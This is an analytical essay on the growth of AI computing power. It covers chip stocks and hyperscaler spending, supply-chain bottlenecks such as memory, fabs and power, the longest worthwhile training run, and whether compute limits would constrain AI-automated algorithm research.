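By the end of 2025, manufacturers had sold AI chips with the computing power of about 20 million Nvidia H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). This stock had tripled within a year. OpenAI had the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s, or 10 to 15% of the chips in operation, and its computing power had roughly quadrupled in each of the previous two years. Together, OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI laboratories of Google and Meta probably used less than half of the total. Other language models, recommender systems and scientific models likely account for much of the rest.

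The computing power used in training runs can grow faster than the world's stock of chips for a while, because developers can run them for longer, rent a larger share of the stock, or move chips from other work. Longer runs once accounted for most of this extra growth. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* found that the computing power behind frontier runs grew about 2.4 times a year, barely faster than the stock of Nvidia chips, which grew 2.3 times.

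More recently, the largest developers have been increasing their share. In an illustration by Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic start with a combined 20% of the stock and quadruple their compute every year while the stock triples. Their share doubles in two and a half years and passes 80% within five. Growth in the stock has since slowed, and Epoch AI's *AI chips* puts the latest yearly growth in computing capacity at 2.6 times. At that rate, two developers who started with 20% and kept quadrupling their compute would need the whole stock in less than four years.

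Once a developer can't increase its share of the stock any further, its compute can grow only as fast as the stock does. It would reach that limit sooner if several developers grew equally fast. Progress would continue because the stock would keep growing, but a trend of 5 times a year would eventually have to fall to about half that.

The size of data centres matters too, since a training run is easier to organise on one site than across several. Epoch AI reports that the record for computing power on a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or grown about 3.3 times a year. The current record holder, xAI's Colossus 2, has the equivalent of 1.5 million H100s. Meta expects its Hyperion site to reach 3.7 million by January 2028. If no other site overtakes Hyperion, the record will grow only a little more than twofold a year until then.

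### How long spending can make up the difference

Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta spent over $210 billion on capital projects in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). They plan to spend $720 to $740 billion in the whole year. Their third-quarter spending equaled 84% of what they spent in all of 2024, which implies a 2024 total of about $250 billion and, if they meet their 2026 plan, growth of about 71% a year since then.

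Before adjusting for inflation, price-performance grows 45% a year. If spending grows 70%, the computing power bought each year should grow by 1.7 × 1.45, or about 2.5 times. Epoch AI measures the same growth in actual chip sales, so the calculation describes recent years well. It also shows what slower spending would do:

| Growth of spending | Computing power bought each year grows by | Growth over five years |
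|---|---|---|
| 70% (recent trend) | 2.5 times a year | 91 times |
| 35% (half the trend) | 2.0 times a year | 29 times |
| 24% (growth of the four firms' operating cash) | 1.8 times a year | 19 times |
| 5% (rough growth of the world economy) | 1.5 times a year | 8 times |

If spending grew only as fast as the economy, nearly all growth in computing power would come from better chips. Improvements in price-performance would then cap that growth, which they have not done so far.

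The stock would respond slowly because it includes chips from earlier years. If the firms had held spending at its 2025 level and kept all their old chips, the stock would still have doubled in 2026. It would have grown by a factor of 1.7 the next year and 1.6 the year after, with the annual growth factor then falling towards 1.45.

The table assumes that chips make up a constant share of capital spending, but this share can change. The Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網 reports in *微軟資本支出低於預期* that Microsoft now puts about 75% of its capital spending into short-lived assets such as processors, up from 50% a year earlier. Such a shift lets computing power grow faster than spending for a time. Price-performance could move either way in a slowdown. Chipmakers would gain experience more slowly, but weak demand might force Nvidia to cut its margin, giving buyers a one-time gain.

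Cash is already a constraint. According to *Yapay zekâ için servet harcadılar!*, a Turkish financial report, the four firms invested $496.7 billion in the first nine months of 2026, up 93% from a year earlier, while their cash from operations rose only 24%, to $498 billion. They can also borrow. LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* reports that they and Oracle issued $218 billion of investment-grade bonds in those nine months.

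Forecasts for 2027 differ on whether spending growth will slow. Fitzgerald thinks the four firms will likely spend a trillion dollars, which would be growth of about 37%, roughly half the recent rate. Bank of America estimates that the large cloud firms will spend up to $1.163 trillion, with spending about $163 billion above their cash flow, according to LaC News24. Nvidia's Colette Kress has forecast about $1.3 trillion for the five largest, according to the German investor article *Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta*.

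Under any of these forecasts, the leading developers could not keep quadrupling their compute each year once they run out of chips to take from others. Total computing power would then have to quadruple each year too, so spending would have to grow about 2.7 times a year even with better chips. Starting from Epoch AI's rough figure of $1 trillion in 2027, spending would reach $19 trillion in 2030, or between a sixth and a fifth of today's world output. Epoch AI considers such growth feasible only if AI dramatically speeds up the economy.

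### Lead times that grow with the investment

In 2025, Epoch AI argued that growth in compute would slow well before money ran out. Its argument starts from the uncertainty of returns. Investors who don't know whether a thousandfold expansion would pay for itself should prefer to expand about tenfold, see what the resulting products earn, and then decide again. The time from planning a project to using the finished model, its lead time, therefore determines how soon they can take the next step. And lead times get longer as projects get larger:

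| Investment in compute | Main constraint | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Under $30 million | Renting chips | Almost none |
| $30 million to $1 billion | Buying chips | About half a year |
| $3 billion | Building a data centre | 1 to 2 years |
| $10 to 30 billion | Building a very large data centre or a power plant | 2 to 3 years |
| $30 billion | Upgrading a fab | 2 years |
| $300 billion | Building a new fab | 4 to 5 years |

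The lead time rises by four to five years between $30 million and $300 billion, a span of four tenfold steps, so each step adds about a year. OpenAI had over $15 billion worth of compute at the time, growing about 2.2-fold a year. A simple extrapolation gave a trillion-dollar stock around 2030, but Epoch AI moved that date to around 2035 to account for the longer lead times.

A lengthening delay, unlike a constant one, lowers the growth rate. If developers start projects at a rate that grows by a factor of 2.2 a year, and every tenfold increase in finished compute adds a year to the wait, finished compute grows by a factor of only 1.8 a year. With this effect alone, the trillion-dollar stock would arrive in about 2032 or 2033. Epoch AI gives a later date because it lets the delays accumulate from step to step.

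The size of the delay is uncertain. Epoch AI said a tenfold increase might add only four months, and elsewhere in the same article it gave a central estimate of eight months instead of a year. With a four-month delay, finished compute in the example would grow by a factor of 2.0 a year, so growth would hardly slow. xAI built its first Colossus data centre in 122 days, and developers can apply for permits before they have the money. Epoch AI still expected a slowdown, with less compute for experiments and slower progress in AI. It thought training runs could keep growing fivefold a year for another year or two if developers gave them a larger share of their chips.

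OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as in 2025. One reason spending can grow this fast is that developers can rent computing power that others have already built. Anthropic, for example, took over all of Colossus 1, with computing power equal to about 300,000 H100s, without waiting for a new site. Developers can do this only while other firms have chips to rent out.

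Large investors have also been less cautious than the argument assumes. According to Fitzgerald, Google had $924 billion in future purchase commitments at the end of September 2026, along with $152 billion in leases that had not yet begun and other obligations. Firms that place orders years ahead don't wait for the returns on one expansion before starting the next. This is riskier, because they will owe the money even if demand is lower than expected.

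### From lithography machines to the grid

Chips in use depend on several layers of supply, and in a very simple model, every layer grows at the rate of the slowest. A calculator from the Stanford course MSE 435 works this way. Its default settings have energy capacity growing 15% a year, so computing power also grows 15%, whereas the real figure in recent years has been about 150%. Its makers call it a toy. Its growth rate is too low because AI can take a growing share of a resource whose total grows slowly, and new chips do more with each unit of that resource. For example, OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year on three times the electricity.

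The lithography machines that print circuits on wafers, made by the Dutch company ASML, are furthest upstream in the chip supply chain. Epoch AI estimates that they take 12 to 18 months to arrive, and that installing them and raising output brings the total to about two years. ASML has announced plans to expand its output, according to Capital Regime Intelligence's investment newsletter, *Weekly AI Bottleneck Intelligence*.

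The fabs that use these machines are expanding on a large scale. 张 reports in *台积电法说会* that TSMC had nearly 25 construction projects under way in October 2026. One is an additional 3-nanometre fab in Taiwan, which should start volume production in the first half of 2028, less than two years after it was announced. That would be faster than the three to five years TSMC's chairman gave in April, though the company may have prepared the site earlier.

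Most advanced packaging for AI chips uses a TSMC technique called CoWoS. Figures that Epoch AI collected from industry analysts show TSMC's monthly CoWoS capacity rising from 13,000–16,000 wafers at the end of 2023 to 65,000–75,000 at the end of 2025. Packaging was the main bottleneck in late 2024 and early 2025, but the shortage eased as this capacity arrived, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026). Memory makers respond more slowly. They cut capacity in their last slump and need two to three years to add more, according to The Primer Desk's *How AI Data Centers Get Built* (2026).

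| Layer | Time to add capacity | Recent growth | AI's share of supply | Sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lithography machines | 1 to 1.5 years from order to delivery | Expansion planned | Not separately measured | Epoch AI, Capital Regime Intelligence |
| Fabs | 2 to 3 years, then 1 to 2 to ramp up | TSMC's revenue: about 1.44 times in 2026 | About 12% of advanced logic in 2025 | TSMC, 张, Epoch AI |
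| Advanced packaging | About a year to ease the shortage of 2024 | Capacity: about 1.9 times in 2025 | Over 90% in 2025 | Epoch AI, Epoch AI |
| High-bandwidth memory | 2 to 3 years | Sales: 1.9 times in 2025 | Over 90% in 2025 | The Primer Desk, Epoch AI |
| Power plants | 2 to 3 years; 5 for a gas turbine | Electricity use by data centres: 1.17 times in 2025 | All data centres: 4.4% of US electricity in 2023 | Epoch AI, currentclimatedp, IEA, The Primer Desk |
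| Grid connection | 55 months for a typical US power plant | Wait up from 36 months in 2015 | Not separately measured | Berkeley Lab |

The layers that take longest to build have not always been the ones that limit growth, because AI uses a much larger share of some layers than others. AI chips used only about an eighth of the world's advanced logic wafers in 2025, so their designers could get more by outbidding the makers of phones and computers. But AI chips already used nearly all of the HBM and CoWoS packaging, so further growth had to wait for new capacity. Designers won't be able to keep taking logic wafers from other buyers for long. If AI's use of wafers doubled every year and total capacity stayed the same, its share would rise from 12% to 96% in three years.

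### What binds in late 2026

Memory is the strongest candidate for the tightest layer. The four largest American designers of AI chips consumed nearly all of the HBM supply in the second half of 2025, and in May 2026 Epoch AI expected the shortage to continue through 2027. According to Epoch AI, memory's share of these designers' spending on chip components rose from 52% at the start of 2024 to 63% at the end of 2025. This suggests that memory prices rose, though newer chips also contain more memory. In October, Microsoft's finance chief Amy Hood named higher memory and storage costs among the reasons its spending would accelerate in the first half of 2027.

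The evidence that TSMC's factories limit the supply of AI chips comes mostly from TSMC and its customers. CNAS (2026), an American think tank, reports that a Broadcom executive said TSMC was reaching the limits of its capacity, and that leaders of AI companies consistently named chip manufacturing as the bottleneck. According to Exame's *TSMC tem lucro recorde com IA* (2026), TSMC's management said in October that demand for AI chips still far exceeded what it could supply. A supplier has reasons to emphasise strong demand, but TSMC's claim is more believable because the company is spending $60 to 64 billion on capacity this year.

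Memory supply and TSMC's capacity may both be close to limiting the growth of computing power, and different firms can face different limits. Nvidia reserved large volumes of wafers, packaging and memory early, while Google had trouble securing some components in time, according to the research firm TrendForce in I-Connect007's *AI Competition Turns into a Supply Chain Arms Race*.

Power and buildings also hold up individual projects. Microsoft spent $45.2 billion in the third quarter instead of the planned $50 billion because some of the companies it rents computing capacity from delivered late. The delays don't show whether those companies lacked chips, electricity or finished buildings. Capital Regime Intelligence reports that some electrical transformers take more than 160 weeks to arrive after being ordered. According to TBPN Digest (2026), OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman thought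 that chips were the constraint in early 2026 but that energy would probably become the constraint by 2027. That is plausible but depends on how quickly chip supply grows.

### How far high prices have relieved the shortages

Economists would expect shortages like these to shrink over time, because high prices encourage suppliers to add capacity and buyers to find substitutes. Renting an AI chip for an hour cost about 30% more in May 2026 than at the start of the year, according to Epoch AI, even though existing chips normally get cheaper as better ones appear.

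Packaging fits the expected pattern best, since capacity nearly quintupled in two years. Memory buyers already pay high prices, and some have reportedly offered to fund new production lines at the Korean memory maker SK Hynix, and even its lithography machines. This funding would remove much of SK Hynix's risk, but the lines would still take time to build.

So far, the response has kept supply growing quickly, but supply has not caught up with demand. Sales of computing power are still growing 2.5-fold a year, down from about 6-fold in 2023. There are signs of a further slowdown, but Epoch AI finds them statistically insignificant and suggests they may reflect a lull before Nvidia's Rubin chips appear in the sales figures.

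Substituting one kind of chip for another only partly relieves shortages. Broadcom doubled its shipments of Google's chips between the second and third quarters of 2026, to the equivalent of 2 million H100s, more than OpenAI's entire stock at the end of 2025. These chips may help a buyer who can't get Nvidia's, but they also need TSMC's wafers and scarce memory.

Chip designers can also change what each chip does well. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its arithmetic capacity grew 2.6-fold. The estimate for agents accounts for memory and communication between chips, which limit this kind of work. But the extra capacity comes partly from putting more memory on each chip, which worsens the memory shortage. Nvidia's B300, for example, has 288 gigabytes of HBM, about twice as much as the H200.

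Data centres have several ways to get electricity. TBPN Digest points out that they can use gas plants or banks of engines, and that Cummins alone makes roughly a million diesel engines a year, some of which could generate power. There is no comparable alternative to a leading-edge fab. Upcurious' *Which AI Bottleneck Matters Most Right Now?* cites one analyst who considers power and packaging shortages solvable and expects fabs to be the more lasting limit.

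By currentclimatedp's count, developers have begun building less than a tenth of the on-site generation they have proposed. In *The AI Infrastructure Gigacycle*, the consultancy Creative Strategies expects many such attempts to fail. On-site power can get an individual data centre running years before its grid connection arrives, but developers compete with power companies for the same gas turbines and face the same five-year wait.

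## How long a training run should last

Developers can also get more compute from the same chips by running them for longer. But a long run has to start early, with the chips and algorithms available at the time, and a rival who starts later can use better ones. Beyond a certain length, the later run overtakes the earlier one. *The longest training run* (Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2022) calculates that length.

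In 1999, Gottbrath, Bailin and other astronomers at the University of Arizona did a similar calculation, half in jest, in *The Effects of Moore's Law and Slacking on Large Computations*. They assumed that the computing speed a fixed budget can buy doubles every 18 months. Under that assumption, a calculation that would take 41 months on today's computer finishes soonest if you wait a year and then buy a new one. The new computer needs 26 months, so the result arrives about three months sooner. Any calculation that takes less than 26 months on today's computer should start immediately.

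### When to start

Sevilla and colleagues consider a developer who has to finish by a fixed date and wants as much compute as possible for the money. A run of L years has to start L years before that date, with the chips then on sale. Suppose the price-performance of chips grows at a continuous rate g, which is the natural logarithm of the yearly growth factor. Chips bought L years early are then only e^(−gL) times as good as chips bought on the final day, so

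compute by the deadline ∝ L · e^(−gL)

A longer run increases L but reduces e^(−gL). The derivative is e^(−gL) · (1 − gL), which is zero when L = 1/g.

Adding a month to a ten-month run gives the chips about 10% more time to work, but the developer has to buy them a month earlier and so misses a month of improvement. The extra month is worthwhile if chips improve by less than 10% a month. The gain and the loss are equal when L = 1/g.

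A developer who waits may also get better algorithms and a larger budget. These multiply the useful compute, so g becomes the sum of the continuous growth rates. Sevilla and colleagues put the rates at 0.281 for price-performance (1.32 times a year), 0.541 for algorithmic efficiency (1.72 times) and 1.03 for budgets (2.8 times).

| What improves while the developer waits | g | Longest worthwhile run |
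|---|---|---|
| Chips | 0.281 | 3.55 years |
| Chips and algorithms | 0.822 | 1.22 years |
| Chips and budgets | 1.31 | 9.1 months |
| Chips, algorithms and budgets | 1.85 | 6.5 months |

Sevilla and colleagues originally gave the last figure as 2.52 months, which doesn't follow from their formula, and corrected it to 6.5 months in June 2023. The old figure still appears in the article's conclusion and in copies of the first version. Epoch AI has also quoted a limit of 6 months, which is probably the corrected figure rounded down.

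All four rows assume that developers can't add chips during a run. If they can, they have no reason to delay the start until the budget grows, because they can spend the extra money when it arrives. The limit for chips and budgets then returns to about 3.6 years. But the model also assumes that developers keep the training recipe they start with, so if they start early, even chips bought later have to use an old recipe. In May 2026, Sevilla and colleagues added a calculation for this case, with all three sources of improvement, and found a limit of 10.2 months.

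These limits depend most on the rate of algorithmic progress, which is also the least certain input. Sevilla and colleagues took this rate from a study of image recognition, in which the compute needed for the same result fell 44-fold in seven years. They suspected that progress in language models was faster, which would make the best run shorter.

Missing the optimal length by a moderate amount doesn't lower the result very much. A run half as long as the best one still delivers 82% of the maximum, and a run twice as long delivers 74%.

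### How long runs have lasted

Epoch AI has collected training times for many models. Among the largest language models of their day, the lengths were:

| Model | Published | Training time | Training compute (operations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 15 days | 3.1 × 10²³ |
| Gopher | December 2021 | 38 days | 6.3 × 10²³ |
| PaLM | April 2022 | 64 days | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 95 days | 2.1 × 10²⁵ |
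| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | December 2023 | 100 days | 5.0 × 10²⁵ |
| Llama 3.1-405B | July 2024 | 89 days | 3.8 × 10²⁵ |
| Grok 3 | February 2025 | 90 days | 3.5 × 10²⁶ |

Smaller runs vary more in length. Falcon-180B took 180 days to train, using about a hundredth of Grok 3's compute. The American start-up Arcee AI trained a 400-billion-parameter model in 33 days on 2,048 Nvidia B300 chips, according to The Decoder's *Arcee AI spent half its venture capital*.

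In its newest estimate of the limit, from 2025, Epoch AI assumes that algorithmic efficiency triples each year and price-performance grows by a factor of 1.35. The natural logarithms of these factors sum to 1.40, so the longest worthwhile run is 8.6 months, with a 90% confidence interval of 6.1 to 14.2 months. If runs keep lengthening as they have since 2020, Epoch AI expects them to reach the limit around May 2027, though the interval for that date runs from August 2025 to September 2029.

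This estimate leaves out growing budgets, on the grounds that developers can now add chips during a run. But the calculation that Sevilla and colleagues added in 2026 shows that budgets still matter when the algorithms are fixed at the start. If spending on chips grows 2.6-fold a year, their formula with the newer rates gives a limit of just under 7 months.

The 2027 date also depends on runs continuing to lengthen, and the table gives some reason to doubt that they will. Most of the lengthening happened before GPT-4. The three later runs lasted about three months each, although that is a small sample and developers don't always disclose how long they trained.

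If training runs stop getting longer, training compute will grow only about 3.6 times a year unless developers make up the difference with more chips. To keep compute growing 5 times a year while price-performance grows 1.35 times a year, they would have to increase spending on chips about 3.7 times a year instead of 2.6. Between GPT-4 and Grok 3, developers made up most of the difference. Training compute rose 17-fold, or about 4.3 times a year, while the length of the run hardly changed.

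Using more chips instead of more time has its own limit, because the chips in a run have to exchange data. According to Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training*, runs of at most three months become inefficient above about 2 × 10²⁸ operations with the technology of the time. That is 57 times the compute of Grok 3, or about two and a half years of growth at the recent rate. Developers who reach that point would have a new reason to train for longer. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* allows for uncertainty about run length by assuming runs of two to nine months.

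### Whether developers plan this way

The main objection is that developers don't choose run lengths the way the model assumes. *Empirical evidence against the longest training run*, a paper from Epoch AI's 2023 mentorship programme with Harvard students, tested the model on 95 past runs. If developers timed their runs to get the best chips, most should have used recent ones, but the chips were 2.5 years old on average and offered only about half the best available price-performance. Longer runs also didn't use worse chips than shorter runs in the same year, except in 2016, for which the data contained only four runs.

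The study suggests several reasons. New chips arrive every one to two years, so delaying a three-month run by a few weeks usually gains nothing. Developers can use their chips for other work after a run, so the run doesn't have to repay their full price. People from the open-source research group EleutherAI added that progress in hardware and algorithms is too hard to predict for anyone to plan around it.

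These are good reasons not to use the model to predict the length of a particular run, and the study found with more than 95% confidence that the model misdescribes past decisions. But it found the limits plausible, because the longest of the 95 runs took six months. Sevilla and colleagues argue that developers don't have to follow the model deliberately, because many laboratories start runs at different times, and the one whose run is closest to the best length will release the AI model trained with the most compute.

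Epoch AI's reply to the study gives a more realistic account, in which developers mostly weigh the improvement they see during training against the attention and market share they lose by releasing later. In the model, a three-month run delivers about two thirds as much effective compute as an 8.6-month run that finishes on the same day. It also occupies the chips for only about a third of the time, leaving them free for the developer's other work. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports an estimate that a run of 10²⁷ operations would have needed at least 200,000 of the roughly 500,000 chips OpenAI then had. Runs of about three months therefore make sense even if the limit is much higher.

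### Base models that developers use more than once

The model treats each run as a separate project that ends in a finished product, but developers now often spend months pretraining a general base model and then build several products from it through post-training. *Exploring Claude/GPT Knowledge Cutoffs* tried to identify these shared bases by asking models about dated events and finding where their knowledge ran out. It estimates that Anthropic's models from Claude Opus 4.7 onwards share a base whose training data end in late December 2025, and that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 has a different base from GPT-5.5, but warns that such guesses may be wrong.

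OpenAI published better evidence in November 2026. It measured how well its base models predict text outside their training data, using a score called log-perplexity, in which lower is better. The blogger thezvi points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-5.2's base model scored about the same as GPT-4's from almost three years earlier. GPT-4.5, a larger model, did better. Most of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 therefore seems to have come from post-training. GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5, though Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 (but GPT-6 probably won't)* treats this as an exception to the long-run trend.

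This weakens the argument against long pretraining runs. If a developer can apply a new post-training method to an old base model, it doesn't have to delay pretraining until the method exists. Only improvements that must be in place from the start should count towards g. If half of algorithmic progress, measured in logarithms, can be added later, the limit on pretraining rises from 8.6 months to about 14. Developers can also release a product from an unfinished base model, which makes a long run less commercially risky.

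Improvements to pretraining are still a reason to start a new run. In OpenAI's data, base models began to improve again with GPT-5.3, and GPT-6.2 scored far better than GPT-5.2. In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, Raschka (2026) cites the same data as evidence that pretraining is still improving. But the measurements use little text, and thezvi reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the trend's shape may be an artefact.

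OpenAI Five, an older OpenAI system that played the video game *Dota 2*, trained for 296 days while its developers kept changing the design. When OpenAI trained the final design from scratch, it needed only about 20% as much compute. Keeping the old model had let work continue without interruption, but much of the compute had gone into versions that the developers later replaced.

### Faster algorithms and shorter runs

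Faster progress in algorithms shortens the longest worthwhile training run, but the slower activity of training does not cap the benefit of that progress. If algorithmic efficiency grew tenfold a year instead of threefold, the longest worthwhile run would fall from 8.6 months to 4.6. Each run would have about half the time to use its chips, but this would be a one-time reduction in compute. The faster algorithms would make up for it in about six months, and effective compute would then keep growing at the higher rate.

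If algorithmic efficiency grew more slowly, by a factor of only 1.5 a year, training runs of up to 17 months would be worthwhile, and developers could get about twice as much compute from the same chips as in an 8.6-month run. The extra compute would soften a slowdown for a while, but it couldn't restore the old growth rate, because runs could double in length only once before reaching the new limit.

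A shorter run doesn't shorten the whole development cycle by the same proportion. Epoch AI's Denain and Wu describe the final run as the last step in a long process, after developers have run experiments at various scales, generated synthetic data and trained models they never release.

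## Algorithm research that depends on experiments

Better algorithms let developers get a more capable model out of the same chips, but finding those algorithms also takes chips. Researchers usually have to test a new training method on trial runs, which use experimental compute, the computation that goes into research rather than into a model for release. If AI systems learn to do research, the number of researchers could grow quickly, while the supply of chips would keep growing at its own pace. Algorithms would then improve faster only to the extent that more thinking can make up for a lack of experiments.

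### When researchers become plentiful

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, treat this as a question about σ, the elasticity of substitution, for research compute and research labour. They write the rate at which a developer's algorithms improve as

dA/dt = θ · A^φ · F(K, L)^λ

A is the quality of the algorithms, K is research compute and L is research labour. F combines K and L into research effort with the same constant-elasticity formula as before, and θ (theta) sets the overall pace. The exponent φ (phi) determines whether improvements get harder to find. If it is below 1, the same effort brings a smaller percentage gain as the algorithms get better. λ (lambda) accounts for duplicated work. At λ = 0.8, doubling the effort raises the rate of improvement by only 74%.

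Now suppose that an AI system can do everything a human AI researcher does. Better algorithms let the developer run more copies of it on the same chips, so once the copies outnumber the humans, L grows in proportion to A. Whitfill and Wu keep the number of chips fixed and ask whether growth then becomes explosive, with a percentage rate that rises without limit. The answer depends on σ:

| σ | Research effort in the long run | Condition for explosive growth | Effect of each doubling of A on its growth rate (example) |
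|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | Approaches a ceiling set by compute | φ > 1 | Falls to 0.71 times |
| Exactly 1 | Grows as A^(1 − a), where a is the weight of compute | φ + (1 − a)λ > 1 | Falls to 0.93 times |
| Above 1 | Grows in proportion to A | φ + λ > 1 | Rises to 1.23 times |

The example in the last column assumes φ = 0.5, λ = 0.8 and a = 0.5. With σ above 1, each doubling of A takes 0.81 times as long as the one before. Growth is explosive because all future doublings together would take just 5.3 times as long as the first. With σ below 1, extra researchers eventually add nothing, and each doubling takes 1.41 times as long as the one before.

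If σ is below 1, explosive growth would require φ to exceed 1. Whitfill and Wu find this fairly implausible, because a constant number of human researchers could then set off an explosion without AI. Ege Erdil and colleagues earlier found it possible that φ + λ exceeds 1, though the evidence was mixed. An explosion driven by software alone is therefore plausible if σ is above 1 and implausible if it is below.

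### Opposite estimates from the same data

Nobody has observed a laboratory with unlimited AI researchers, so Whitfill and Wu inferred σ from how developers reacted as compute became cheaper relative to wages. A developer who wants a given amount of research effort at the lowest cost will choose K and L so that

ln(K/L) = σ · ln(w/r) + a constant

where w is the wage, r is the price of compute and σ is the slope to be estimated.

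They collected 27 firm-years of data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Headcounts came from the business database PitchBook, and training compute and chip rental prices came from Epoch AI. Wages came from financial statements where available, and otherwise from job postings and salary websites. Using a regression that allowed for lasting differences between firms, they estimated σ at 2.58 with a standard error of 0.34, which would make compute and researchers strong substitutes.

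Whitfill and Wu also tried a version in which researchers need near-frontier experiments, whose size keeps pace with the largest models. They measured the number of these experiments by dividing research compute by the compute of the developer's training runs. They estimated σ at −0.10 (standard error 0.18). A negative σ is impossible in the theory, so they read the result as roughly zero, the value for perfect complements such as left and right shoes.

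A simplified example shows how this can happen. Suppose that over some years wages rise tenfold relative to the price of compute, training runs and research compute both grow 1,000-fold, and the number of researchers grows 2.5-fold:

| | Raw compute | Near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Price relative to a researcher's wage | 0.1 times | 100 times |
| Quantity per researcher | 400 times | 0.4 times |
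| Spending relative to wages | 40 times | 40 times |
| Implied σ | 2.6 | 0.2 |

The developer spends the same amount of money in both columns. As raw compute gets cheaper, the developer buys so much more of it that its share of the budget rises, as happens with a good substitute. Each experiment gets more expensive, because it uses 1,000 times as much compute while compute becomes only ten times cheaper. The developer runs only slightly fewer experiments per researcher, as one would expect with an input that is hard to replace.

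Whitfill and Wu don't say which version is right. If raw compute were the correct input, adding training compute to the regression should not have changed the estimate, but it clearly did. However, the version with experiments rests on weaker data. Whitfill and Wu had no separate figures for research compute, so they set it at a third of training compute for every firm and every year. The number of near-frontier experiments is therefore constant by assumption, and training compute appears on both sides of the equation. The estimate reflects how headcount moved with prices at a given level of training compute, and Whitfill and Wu warn that the estimate could be badly wrong.

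Their robustness checks also leave some doubt about the higher estimate, which fell to 1.49 for the years from 2020 and to 0.89 with a different calculation of compute prices. They describe the results as qualitatively similar, but 0.89 is below 1, though only by about one standard error. The estimate for experiments stayed near or below zero in every check.

### How much compute goes to experiments

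The assumption of a third came from a press report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. Epoch AI examined these figures more closely. OpenAI reportedly spent $3 billion on training compute and recorded $1 billion for research compute, a cost it was spreading over several years. Epoch AI assumed two years, which puts research compute for 2024 at $2 billion. Outsiders don't know how OpenAI separates research from training, so Epoch AI added the two, for a total of $5 billion in research and development (R&D). It then estimated the cost of the final training runs for released models, such as GPT-4.5, from the number of chips, the length of the runs and rental prices.

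Denain and Wu compared the result with two Chinese developers that had disclosed their spending before listing on the Hong Kong stock exchange:

| Developer | Period | R&D compute spending | Share for final runs | Other R&D compute for each dollar of final runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | $9.40 |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | $3.40 |
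| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | $7.10 |

Not all of the remainder went to experiments. Experiments leave chips idle more often than final runs do, so their share of the computation is probably smaller than their share of the spending. Even so, OpenAI probably used several times as much compute for research as for its final runs.

This error may not affect the estimates of σ. If research compute was always nine times training compute instead of a third, every value of K in the regression is too low by the same factor, which changes only the constant. But the estimates are wrong if the ratio changed over time. If research compute in the example had grown only 100-fold while training runs grew 1,000-fold, the implied σ would be 1.6 for raw compute and 0.7 for experiments, so the two estimates would be much closer. None of the three developers has published figures showing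 how its ratio changed.

Epoch AI concludes that learning from competitors does not remove the cost of experiments. MiniMax's higher share for final runs is consistent with developers behind the frontier needing fewer experiments because they can copy what worked for others. But that share falls to about 12% without the company's video models, and Z.ai's share is close to OpenAI's. If learning from competitors does not remove the cost of experiments, it seems less likely that good ideas alone would.

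### Gains that appear only at large scale

Compute would limit algorithmic progress more directly if the best algorithms helped only in large training runs. A 2024 study by Anson Ho and colleagues estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of language-model performance fell 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to trace that gain to particular inventions.

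The researchers began with a small transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models, and swapped its modern components for older ones. After each change, they measured how much more compute the model needed to predict text equally well. Most of the modern components had reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. All the tested improvements together reduced it by a factor of 7.9 compared with an LSTM, the type of network that language models used before the transformer. Multiplying the separate reductions would have given 21.7, so the improvements partly overlap.

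Gundlach and colleagues then included published estimates for three improvements they had not tested: mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each token (a factor of 2), better training data (3) and better ways of dividing text into tokens (1.6). This brought the total to about 76. The earlier estimate was 290 times as large.

Most of the missing gain appeared when they varied the size of the models. They trained transformers with 1.6 to 29 million parameters and LSTMs of similar sizes. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a transformer to reach a modest level of accuracy, and 29 times as much to reach a higher level. Extending the two trends to the larger training runs of 2017 gives a factor of about 77. The other modern components made almost no difference to the trend, so their compute savings seem to be the same at every scale.

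Gundlach and colleagues found one more gain that depends on scale. In 2020, a group led by Jared Kaplan published a rule for dividing compute between a larger model and more training data, and the rule favoured larger models too strongly. The "Chinchilla" rule of 2022 corrected it, and the saving grows with the size of the run. For a typical notable model of 2023, with 1.3 × 10²² operations, the three parts are:

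| Change | Compute saved at 2023 scale |
|---|---|
| From LSTMs to early transformers | 352 times |
| From the Kaplan rule to the Chinchilla rule | 3.7 times |
| Other improvements | 2.6 times |
| Together | about 3,360 times |

Measured in logarithms, 88% of the gain depends on scale. At 10¹⁶ operations, progress over the same period is about 20-fold, less than the 32-fold gain Moore's law would bring in ten years.

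If a developer trains larger mixture-of-experts models each year without inventing anything, the models' efficiency relative to LSTMs grows by about 63% a year, while their efficiency relative to ordinary transformers stays at exactly double. Some of the progress that forecasters credit to new algorithms may therefore come from growth in compute, and it would stop if compute stopped growing.

New algorithms could also be harder to discover, because an invention that cuts the compute needed for a large run by a factor of several hundred may look unremarkable in a small test. Researchers without the compute for a larger test may abandon it. That would support the version of Whitfill and Wu's model in which researchers need near-frontier experiments.

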